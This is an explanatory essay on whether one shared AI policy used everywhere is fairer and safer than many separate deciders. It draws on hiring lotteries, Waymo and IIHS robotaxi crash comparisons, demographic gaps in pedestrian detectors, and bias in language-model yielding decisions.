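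Whether retraining can fix a mistake depends on its cause. Training a model usually involves some chance, such as the random numbers an algorithm starts from. Retraining on the same data can fix a mistake caused by an unlucky draw, but not one caused by a lack of relevant cases in the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand has an unusual background. A dataset of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody like them, and every model trained on it may then reject them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants.

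Models trained differently can also make very similar choices. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of about equally accurate models to select patients for a healthcare program with limited places. They varied the training data, its order and other details. Pairs of these models gave the same patient the same outcome about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for pairs drawn from all possible selections with as many qualified patients. The 75% figure is an ideal that no hospital could reach, because some of those selections can be identified as equally good only after learning which patients were qualified. Still, at 95% agreement, replacing one good model with another changes little for most patients.

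### A lottery near the cutoff

Creel and Hellman recommend deliberately adding randomness to decisions. A program could hold several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, develop the idea and propose a lottery among people near the cutoff.

The moral argument comes from the philosopher John Broome. He distinguishes a person's claim to a good, meaning that they are owed it as a matter of fairness, from the overall benefit of giving it to them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one without a lottery ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives each a chance. Broome thinks that a slightly weaker claim should not reduce someone's chance to zero either, so he favors lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim.

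Taken literally, that would sometimes give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome on similar grounds. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond by proposing that some places go directly to the people with the strongest claims, with a lottery only for the rest.

Suppose 100 people apply to the same ten employers, each of which has 20 interview places and uses the same scores. Without a lottery, all ten employers interview the same 20 people and reject the other 80. Now suppose each employer interviews the top ten and draws the other ten names at random from the next 20 applicants. Each of those 20 has a 50% chance of an interview with each employer, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting none. The number rejected by every employer falls from 80 to about 70.

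Suppose that 70% of the top ten are suitable for the job, 62% of the next ten and 58% of the ten after that. Each employer would interview an average of 13.2 suitable people without the lottery and 13.0 with it, a loss of about 1.5%. A wider gap between the second and third groups would increase this loss. The employers must also draw separately, because a single shared draw would leave the same 80 people without an interview. The 70 people below the borderline group gain nothing either way.

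Jain, Creel and Wilson found losses of a similar size. They used Swiss records to simulate a program with room for a quarter of the unemployed people in the data, intended for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest scores was right about 63% of the time, and filling half of the places by lottery lowered that rate by 0.8%. In a separate simulation, giving up 2% of the expected benefit reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

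A lottery can cause an even smaller loss if it focuses on people whose scores are uncertain. Another test on the Swiss data used 11 versions of a model, each trained on a different sample. People selected by all 11 got a place, and people selected by only some entered a lottery. For one type of model, the loss was 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for an equally large lottery around the cutoff.

### Whether a lottery is fair

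Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when one candidate is better qualified than another. They note that Broome gives no argument for extending lotteries from equal claims to unequal ones. They add that even if Broome is right, a system that gives everyone some chance isn't necessarily fairer than one that doesn't. If the fair chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first person outright would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin would.

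They also question the value of an interview that doesn't lead to a job. In the example, ten more people get at least one interview, but the employers have no more jobs to offer. An interview can provide practice and encouragement, and some people may value having a human consider their application. These benefits are much smaller than the benefit of getting a job.

The best reply is that employers don't know who is better qualified. Jain, Creel and Wilson point out that scores rest on imperfect data and debatable choices about what to measure, so a lottery may sacrifice less accuracy than it appears to. This is convincing when equally good models disagree about an applicant, but much less so when every model ranks the applicant well above the cutoff. A lottery that includes such applicants does seem unfair to them.

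Even supporters of randomization would limit it to scarce goods. Jain, Creel and Wilson reject it in criminal trials, because each defendant is entitled to a verdict based on the facts of the case, whatever happens to other defendants. The same reasoning applies to a car approaching a crosswalk. Pedestrians don't compete for a limited number of safe crossings, so it would be absurd for the car to choose by lot which of them to yield to.

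## The view that one shared policy is safer and fairer than many separate deciders

Defenders of uniformity compare a fleet with the people it replaces. Human drivers get drunk, tired and distracted, and two recruiters can read the same application and reach opposite conclusions. One good policy used everywhere would avoid many of these faults, and engineers could test and improve it in ways that don't work on a million separate people.

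### Human decisions are inconsistent and hard to question

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the title word for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. A standard formula separates it from bias:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error across all deciders, and noise is the standard deviation of their errors around that average. In the earlier example of 10,000 deciders whose one-point leanings for or against a group nearly cancel, there is almost no bias. But every decider is still off by a point, so the noise is about one point and the average squared error is 1. An applicant whom one recruiter marks down isn't helped when another recruiter marks up someone else. A shared policy that leaned half a point against the group would have an average squared error of only 0.25, but its bias would be about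 fifty times as large. Sharing that policy would make individual decisions more accurate but treat the group as a whole worse.

Bias in human decisions is also hard to prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decision-making is often too ambiguous for courts to tell whether anyone discriminated. A recruiter can usually give a plausible reason for a rejection, and may believe it. Nobody can make the recruiter forget the application and judge it again with only the applicant's sex changed.

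An auditor can have a program judge the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If that change alters the outcome in only one case in a thousand, testing one application reveals little, but testing 10,000 should produce about ten changed outcomes. If all ten went against women, that would be strong evidence of bias, since ten fair coin tosses all land the same way only once in 512 tries. The test would still miss some bias, because an application can reveal a person's sex in other ways, such as by mentioning a women's sports team.

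In a second paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), the same four researchers attribute the advantage to how specific algorithms require people to be. A hiring program, for example, needs an explicit target, so an auditor can check whether that target is sales or a manager's ratings, which may reflect the manager's prejudices. The researchers accept that algorithms are opaque in other ways, and say the benefits depend, at a minimum, on someone keeping the version of the program that made the decisions and letting outsiders run it.

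Most of this is an argument for using programs, whether or not everyone uses the same one. Sharing one program also reduces the work of auditing. An industry with a thousand different hiring programs would need a thousand audits, and a thousand developers would have to fix what the audits found.

### One lesson for every copy

A shared policy also lets every copy benefit from what happens to one. Waymo equates its 270 million driverless miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime about 900,000 miles. If a hazard turns up once in ten million miles, only about one driver in eleven would encounter it, usually with no practice. The fleet would have encountered it about 27 times, and engineers could use the recordings to train and test the next version, which every car would then run. A human driver who survives the same hazard teaches almost nobody else. This calculation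 doesn't show how well such fixes work in practice, and a bad update would also reach every car.

### When every group gains

A policy with a bias can still leave everyone better off than before. If the amount of driving around each group stays the same, then

group's new harm ÷ its old harm = growth in its share of all harm × fraction of total harm remaining

A group gains if its share of total harm grows by a smaller factor than total harm shrinks. In the example from Awad and colleagues, Program B raises cyclists' share of deaths from 20% to 95%, a factor of 4.75, but cuts total deaths to a fifth. Cyclist deaths fall to 95% of their previous number (4.75 × 0.2 = 0.95), so even cyclists gain slightly. A fleet that cuts total harm by 80% can make a group worse off only if the group's share more than quintuples.

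The condition is easier to see with two groups of equal size. These injury figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Policy 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Policy 2 | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Under Policy 1, Group B suffers three times as many injuries as Group A, but both groups are far safer than they were with human drivers. Policy 2 cuts total injuries by 40% but leaves Group B worse off. A lower total therefore doesn't show that every group benefits, so someone has to check each group separately.

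### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis provide the best evidence for this view. Smart Cities Dive reported in 2026 that Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of US state highway safety offices, argued that people should judge them by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video.

Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports in the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the overall injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed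 journals, most recently in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles.

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts. The intervals below come from a standard calculation using crash counts inferred from Waymo's figures. The calculation treats the human crash rate as exact, so the intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's crash count.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
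|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

By these figures, each kind of vulnerable road user is better off. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The figures also combine several years of software versions, so they describe a series of policies and not only the current one.

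The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Many of these describe trivial scrapes, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

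This smaller study could not show that cyclists were safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's own data covers over five times as many miles and is much more reassuring about cyclists, though that result depends on Waymo's choice of benchmark.

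### How good the benchmark is

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that such comparisons depend on how researchers build the human benchmark and on where and in what conditions the cars drive. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute used an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Even against the lower benchmark, the five injury crashes that the institute counted for Waymo in San Francisco amount to a rate about 76% lower. There is little doubt that the cars have injury crashes less often than human drivers, but how much less often is uncertain.

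Empty cars account for some of the benefit. About half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect for driverless cars from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But they can't explain why Waymo injures fewer pedestrians. Waymo also notes that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car.

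The comparison also uses a low standard, since average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. Waymo has used an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. The safety researcher Phil Koopman proposes a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the situation, such as by slowing down near a chaotic school drop-off. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them is hard to calculate.

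Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of the data, so the auditability that defenders praise is mostly voluntary so far. Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage, and companies write their own crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

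None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing a policy. They compare one policy with many human drivers, and a thousand differently trained systems might do as well on average if each were as good as Waymo's. The case for sharing a policy depends on how hard it is to build a thousand systems that good.

### An unfair share of what remains

Critics can accept the whole safety record and still object that Policy 1 in the example divides the remaining injuries unfairly. Group B suffers 75% of them, and a developer chose to release the policy that causes them.

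Defenders can reply that delaying the fleet would be worse for the people the objection is meant to protect. If the figures are for one year, a one-year delay while engineers work on the gap would mean 70 more injuries in Group B and 90 more in Group A, which few members of Group B would want.

This is a convincing reason to release Policy 1, but not to leave it unchanged. If an update would reduce injuries to 10 in each group, the fact that human drivers injured 100 does not justify withholding it. Once a better policy exists, Group B's complaint is about the gap between that policy and the one in use. The European Commission's experts took a similar position when they proposed testing for disparities as well as for added risk.

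The choice is harder when narrowing the gap hurts somebody. An update that produced 25 injuries in each group would spare five people in Group B and injure 15 more in Group A. Equality alone seems a poor reason to make that change. An update with 14 injuries in Group A and 27 in Group B would raise the total by only one, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

### Many firms hiring at once

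In hiring, the case for uniformity is more mixed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can make worse hires when they share a slightly better algorithm, but the losses were small. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) studies a market with many firms, where applicants also have preferences about where they work.

Each applicant has a true value that no firm can see. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, which is the true value plus one random error. Under polyculture, each firm sees its own estimate with a separate error of the same typical size. Applicants rank the firms in random order. The result is a stable matching, meaning no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their current matches. Every firm then has the same cutoff score, and each applicant goes to their favorite among the firms whose cutoff they meet.

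In one of the paper's simulations, 25 firms together have jobs for half the applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors are spread evenly from -0.5 to 0.5. For a very large market of this kind, the model's formulas give a cutoff score of 0.50 under monoculture and 0.96 under polyculture. The cutoff is higher under polyculture because each applicant has 25 chances to get a lucky score.

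| Applicant's true value | Any job, monoculture | Any job, polyculture | First-choice job, monoculture | First-choice job, polyculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant. Anyone who meets one firm's cutoff meets them all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, but one bad estimate can shut a strong applicant out of every firm. Under polyculture, each firm makes its own estimate, so a strong applicant almost always finds a job somewhere, though often not at a favorite firm. A weaker applicant with a value of 0.4 can never score above 0.9, so no firm hires them. The number of people without a job is the same in both cases.

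Firms do better under polyculture, and their advantage grows with the number of firms. In this example, the average hire is worth 0.667 under monoculture. Under polyculture, it is worth 0.696 with two firms and 0.749 with 25, just short of the 0.75 that perfect information would give. A shared algorithm could match the two-firm result if its errors were about 20% smaller than those of the separate evaluators, but to match the 25-firm result, its errors would have to be about an eighth as large. The best of two random scores is a poor guide to an applicant's value, but the best of 25 is close to the true value plus the maximum error, so ranking applicants by it puts them in nearly the right order.

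That result depends on the kind of errors evaluators make. If they occasionally overestimate an applicant greatly, adding evaluators makes it more likely that one of them will give a weak applicant a very high score. In follow-up work, Peng and Garg found that with such errors, firms in a very large market under polyculture can end up hiring more or less at random. As in the two-firm model, the advantage of polyculture also depends on evaluators making independent mistakes.

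Peng and Garg also simulated markets of five firms that ranked real people from US census data using simple prediction models, each trained on a different pair of facts about a person. With data from Texas, firms chose better people when they used five different models than when they all shared any one of them in 47 of 50 trials. With data from California, this happened in only 19 of 50. In all 50 Texas trials, applicants got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model.

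Another advantage of monoculture is that applicants gain nothing by sending more applications. Under polyculture, each application is another chance at a lucky score. In the example, a person with a true value of 0.6 who applied to only five of the 25 firms, while everyone else applied to all of them, would have about a 52% chance of a job instead of 98%. This matters for college admissions, where applications cost money. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a form that many US colleges accept, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. However, a student underrated by a shared ranking could not make up for the mistake by applying elsewhere.

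## Do gaps in pedestrian detection change who gets hurt?

Most of the group gaps discussed so far are hypothetical, but there are real ones in pedestrian detectors, the software that looks for people in a car's camera images. If a fleet's detector finds children less reliably than adults, every car in the fleet has that weakness. But researchers test detectors mainly on still images, and a moving car gets many chances to detect someone before hitting them. A large detection gap on still images could therefore mean a large gap in injuries or almost none.

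### Skin tone and loose boxes

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight publicly available detectors on street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted pedestrians into lighter and darker groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how readily it burns in the sun. Labelers often disagreed about small figures, so the researchers kept only large ones, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

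A detector draws a box around each person it finds, and testers compare it with a box drawn by a human:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

The researchers scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding people without raising false alarms. When a detector's box needed 75% overlap with the labelled box to count, the average scores were 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50% overlap, they were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but drawn less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. An inexact box could matter when a car passes close to somebody, but the car would still detect the person.

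Wilson and colleagues warned that their sample was small. They estimated that confirming a five-point gap would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The gap reversed at night for the detector they checked, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

They also tried to reduce the gap by retraining one detector so that errors on darker-skinned people counted three times as much. Under the 75% rule, its score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

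### The 7.5% figure and its revision

King's College London made a more alarming claim in its August 2023 press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reporting that eight detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones. The claim also appears in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, under the entry *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

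The figure came from the first version of a preprint, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), and the revised version doesn't support it. In the revision, the average miss rate was 30.15% for light-skinned people and 29.71% for dark-skinned people. The gap shrank to 0.44 percentage points and changed direction.

Four of their eight detectors look for many kinds of object, and the other four only for pedestrians. The test images came from four datasets: CityPersons, separate day and night sets from EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, the American dataset that Wilson and colleagues had used. Two people labeled the age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and a third settled disagreements. The 8,311 images yielded 16,070 gender labels, 20,115 age labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. A detector found a person if its box overlapped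 the true one by more than 50%, and

miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed)

The researchers compared miss rates between two groups with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference in rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance. They called a gap significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed |
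|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX (general) | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
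| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |

It isn't clear why the skin-tone result changed. The paper's public listing, under the later title *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), shows new versions in March and April 2024 but no reason for the change. King's College London had blamed training images with too few dark-skinned people. That explanation fits poorly with the revised figures, in which five of the eight detectors miss light-skinned people more often.

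The 2019 and 2023 studies also provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because both rely on the same set of street images and the same labeling effort. The revised paper's skin-tone labels cover 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, all from BDD100K. These counts exactly match those in the training set that Wilson and colleagues had labeled, and Li and colleagues say they used existing skin-tone labels.

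The average gap of 0.44 points combines larger gaps in opposite directions. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, while the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points. Only three of the eight gaps were significant, all in general detectors. Such gaps would partly cancel if several fleets used different detectors, as the biases of separate decision-makers would, but not if one fleet carried all the traffic. This is some reason to worry about a shared policy, but the gaps are small, and the pedestrian detectors were so bad at finding people in BDD100K that no company would deploy them as they were.

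### Children

The age gap is far larger. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Brandão found the same weakness in earlier detectors in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019). Splitting the market among several developers would therefore do little for children if each used a detector like these, which is the kind of convergence Liu warned about.

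Averages also hide how unequal the better detectors are. PRNet missed children only 1.4 times as often as adults, mostly because it missed so many adults. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people in both groups, but they missed children about five times as often as adults. As the overall miss rate falls, children can make up a growing share of the people missed.

Only 591 of the age labels were for children. That sample is large enough to establish a gap of 20 points, because the margin of error for one detector's miss rate on children is about four points either way, but it is too small for finer comparisons, such as between day and night.

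| Average miss rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |

The gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. Judging from the night percentages, though, the night sample included only about 70 children, so the margin of error is roughly 11 points and the increase could easily be chance. The change for women is based on more data. There was almost no gender gap by day, but at night all eight detectors missed women more often than men, six of them significantly. Most of the night images came from a separate dataset, so something other than darkness may explain part of the difference between day and night.

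### How much is explained by size

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to size, since children appear smaller in images, and so do the people detectors miss. This is plausible, but these patterns don't show how much of the gap would remain between a child and an adult of the same height in the image. To check whether the scarcity of children affected the result, the researchers randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults. The gap hardly changed, as expected, since discarding adults at random shouldn't change the rate at which detectors miss them. The test doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the detectors on more images of children.

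Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, controlled for size more directly, but they studied posture rather than age. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using marked joint positions to determine each person's posture. At a fairly low confidence setting, the average miss rate was 22.5%. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind.

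When the researchers repeated the tests using only figures more than 110 pixels tall, every gap kept its direction. The gap for legs shrank by 0.1 points, while the gap for elbows grew by 0.6 and the gap between side and back views grew by 1.4. Size alone therefore can't explain these differences. Side views matter most for safety, because a person crossing in front of a car usually has their side to it.

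It remains unknown whether the age gap would persist under the same test. Children might differ from adults in posture as well as size, and wheelchair users might also differ, since their legs don't alternate as they move. None of these detection studies reports a miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left out disability because it is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) had already criticized research in the field for assuming that pedestrians were fully able-bodied. It warned that a model of how walking people behave might poorly predict a wheelchair user's movements.

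The miss rate also depends on a threshold that engineers choose. Detectors give each box a confidence score, and software can ignore boxes that score below the threshold. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 did. Cautious driving software might slow the car for a box that a benchmark would discard. How software treats such boxes matters, since Brandão attributes a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car to a low-confidence detection.

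### From a missed image to an injury

Suppose a camera takes ten images of a pedestrian, and the detector misses children in 44% of images and adults in 24%, which are close to the averages Li and colleagues found. If the misses are independent, the detector misses a child in all ten images about 2.7 times in 10,000, and an adult about 6 times in 10 million. But if whatever hides the person in one image also hides them in the other nine, the detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in all ten. The middle rows below assume that the ten images share a single outcome some of the time and are independent otherwise.

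| How often the ten images share one outcome | Child missed in all ten | Adult missed in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.027% | 0.00006% |
| 10% of the time | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% of the time | 22% | 12% |
| Always | 44% | 24% |

Even a little persistence in misses from one frame to the next matters much more than the independent misses. Misses on real images probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully persistent. A pedestrian looks larger as the car approaches, which makes detection easier, but their clothing and posture can stay the same for seconds, and someone crossing the road stays side-on to the car throughout. Datasets of separate still images can't be used to measure this persistence, so their miss rates are compatible with any row of the table.

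A detector that misses a pedestrian in only some images can still put them in danger, because the car may react late. Driving software links detections from successive images into a track, and it may require several before treating an object as real. If it requires three in a row, and detections are independent from one image to the next, it would need an average of 10.7 images to confirm a child and 5.3 to confirm an adult. At 30 images a second, the difference is 0.18 seconds, during which a car going 50 km/h travels 2.5 meters. A car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared and would have stopped just short of an adult would hit the child at about 21 km/h.

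Other sensors can narrow the gap. Many robotaxis carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, and neither depends on daylight. If lidar missed 1% of both children and adults, independently of the camera, the two sensors together would miss 0.44% of children and 0.24% of adults. The gap would fall from 20 percentage points to 0.2, but they would still miss children about 1.8 times as often as adults. A small body reflects fewer laser pulses, however. If lidar missed 2% of children and 1% of adults, the two sensors together would miss children nearly 3.7 times as often.

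Braking distance then determines whether a late detection hurts anybody. A 1.2-meter child at 40 meters looks as tall as a 1.8-meter adult at 60 meters. Suppose the detector finds people once they reach that height in the image, and the car begins braking half a second later. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 21 meters to stop, so it stops well short of both. At 80 km/h, it needs about 46 meters, so it still stops for the adult but hits the child at about 34 km/h, which could be fatal.

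A child who runs out from behind a parked car is close and looks large, but the car has very little time to react and its cameras may capture only a head and shoulders. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the average miss rate by 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, so being partly hidden may put children at more risk than looking small at a distance.

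Many crashes have causes other than poor detection. A car may detect a pedestrian but wrongly predict that they will stay on the sidewalk. If late detection caused one in ten injuries to adults, and children suffered that kind of injury 1.85 times as often but other kinds equally often, children's overall injury rate would be only 8.5% higher than adults'.

Jie Zhang, one of the researchers on the 2023 paper, was more confident than the evidence supports. In the King's College London press release, Zhang acknowledged that carmakers don't disclose their detection software, but inferred that it probably has the same biases because companies usually build on the same open-source systems. That is a reasonable suspicion about children, since every detector tested was worse at detecting them. But the tests don't show how much of this weakness remains after a company adds its own training data,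 tracking and sensors.

### Stopping for the people it sees

A car that detects every pedestrian must still decide whom to stop for. Some researchers propose leaving such decisions to general-purpose language models, which have learned a lot of human common sense and possibly human prejudice. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such prejudice using 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail about the person, such as their age or a disability, and asked several models whether the car should stop.

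Qwen-3, a small open model, would stop for 92% of pedestrians whose gender wasn't specified, but only 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 would stop for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% in every other disability category. GPT-4o, a larger model, would nearly always stop, and most of its differences between groups weren't significant.

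A bias of this kind would be harder for a car to overcome than a random miss, because taking ten more images doesn't help if the model gives the same answer each time it recognizes a wheelchair. However, the results for paralysed pedestrians may partly reflect a confusing prompt, because the word "paralysed" could suggest that a person isn't moving even when the prompt says they are starting to cross. The researchers also counted only the more probable answer, so a drop in the probability of stopping from 51% to 49% changed a yes to a no. Small differences in probability could therefore produce large differences in stopping rates.

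The image tests are harder to interpret. Researchers can't photograph the same scene repeatedly with only the pedestrian's race changed, so Yoldas and colleagues had each model guess the person's traits and compared its decisions across those guesses. They used only scenes where the model had classified the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop. Even then, the models' median stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30%. Models this inconsistent are unfit to drive, whatever their biases, and their results are weak evidence about the software in robotaxis.

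Human drivers don't treat pedestrians equally either. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes a University of Texas study that recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two intersections in Austin, capturing over 20,000 crossings, more than 3,000 of which involved a direct interaction with a driver. Drivers yielded less often to people who appeared to be male, homeless, or Black or brown. The differences by skin tone and apparent homelessness remained after the researchers accounted for people crossing outside the crosswalk or against the signal. Yoldas and colleagues cite earlier US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross. They note that people who wait too long may grow impatient and take more dangerous gaps in traffic, so unequal yielding can cause injuries even if drivers see every pedestrian.

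A fleet that yielded to everyone equally would remove a disadvantage that some pedestrians face with human drivers, even if its detector were slightly worse at detecting some groups. But a company that trained its cars to imitate human driving could reproduce that disadvantage in every car. Chandra Bhat, who led the Texas study, warns that a driverless car trained on the Austin footage would yield less to the same groups.

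### Evidence that would settle the question

None of the robotaxi crash comparisons described earlier divides injured pedestrians by age or skin tone. But Waymo counted only seven injured pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have injured about 93. Even if all seven belonged to one group, that group would be safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers as long as it made up more than 7.5% of the 93, or about 15% after allowing for chance. A detection gap is therefore unlikely to have left any large group worse off around Waymo's cars. It could still have given one group an unfair share of the seven injuries, but the count is too small to tell. This result may not apply to other companies' cars, especially any that rely on cameras alone.

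Outside researchers could get better evidence without waiting for more injuries. Some of the datasets that Yoldas and colleagues used show the same pedestrian in successive images, so researchers could measure how often a detector that misses a child in one image misses the same child in the next. The results would show which row of the ten-image table is closest to reality, though only for cameras and research detectors.

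The most useful measurement for a deployed fleet is the distance at which a car, using all its sensors, first confirms that a pedestrian is there. Companies could compare this distance for children, adults and wheelchair users at the same speed, in the same light and with the same amount of the body hidden. They would also need to record when each person first came into view, so that someone hidden behind a truck isn't counted as a late detection. Tests with dummies on a closed track could cover combinations that are rare on the road. If the car confirmed children later than adults at distances where it could still stop, the detection gap found in images would also put children in more danger, and engineers could find this before a child was hurt.

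## Do small tilts in AI assistants change what populations do?

A chatbot that recommends one political party slightly too often does so for everyone who asks, and a shopping agent that favors the top of a page does so for every buyer. How much either tilt matters depends on several things besides its size:

outcomes changed = conversations × share on the topic × tilt in the advice × share of people who act on it

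Most tests measure only the tilt. The other figures are harder to get, and they can shrink a large tilt to almost nothing.

### Voting advice

About a week before the October 2025 general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to let chatbots choose their party. It had built voter profiles from the questionnaires of two established voting aids and asked each chatbot for its top three parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat.

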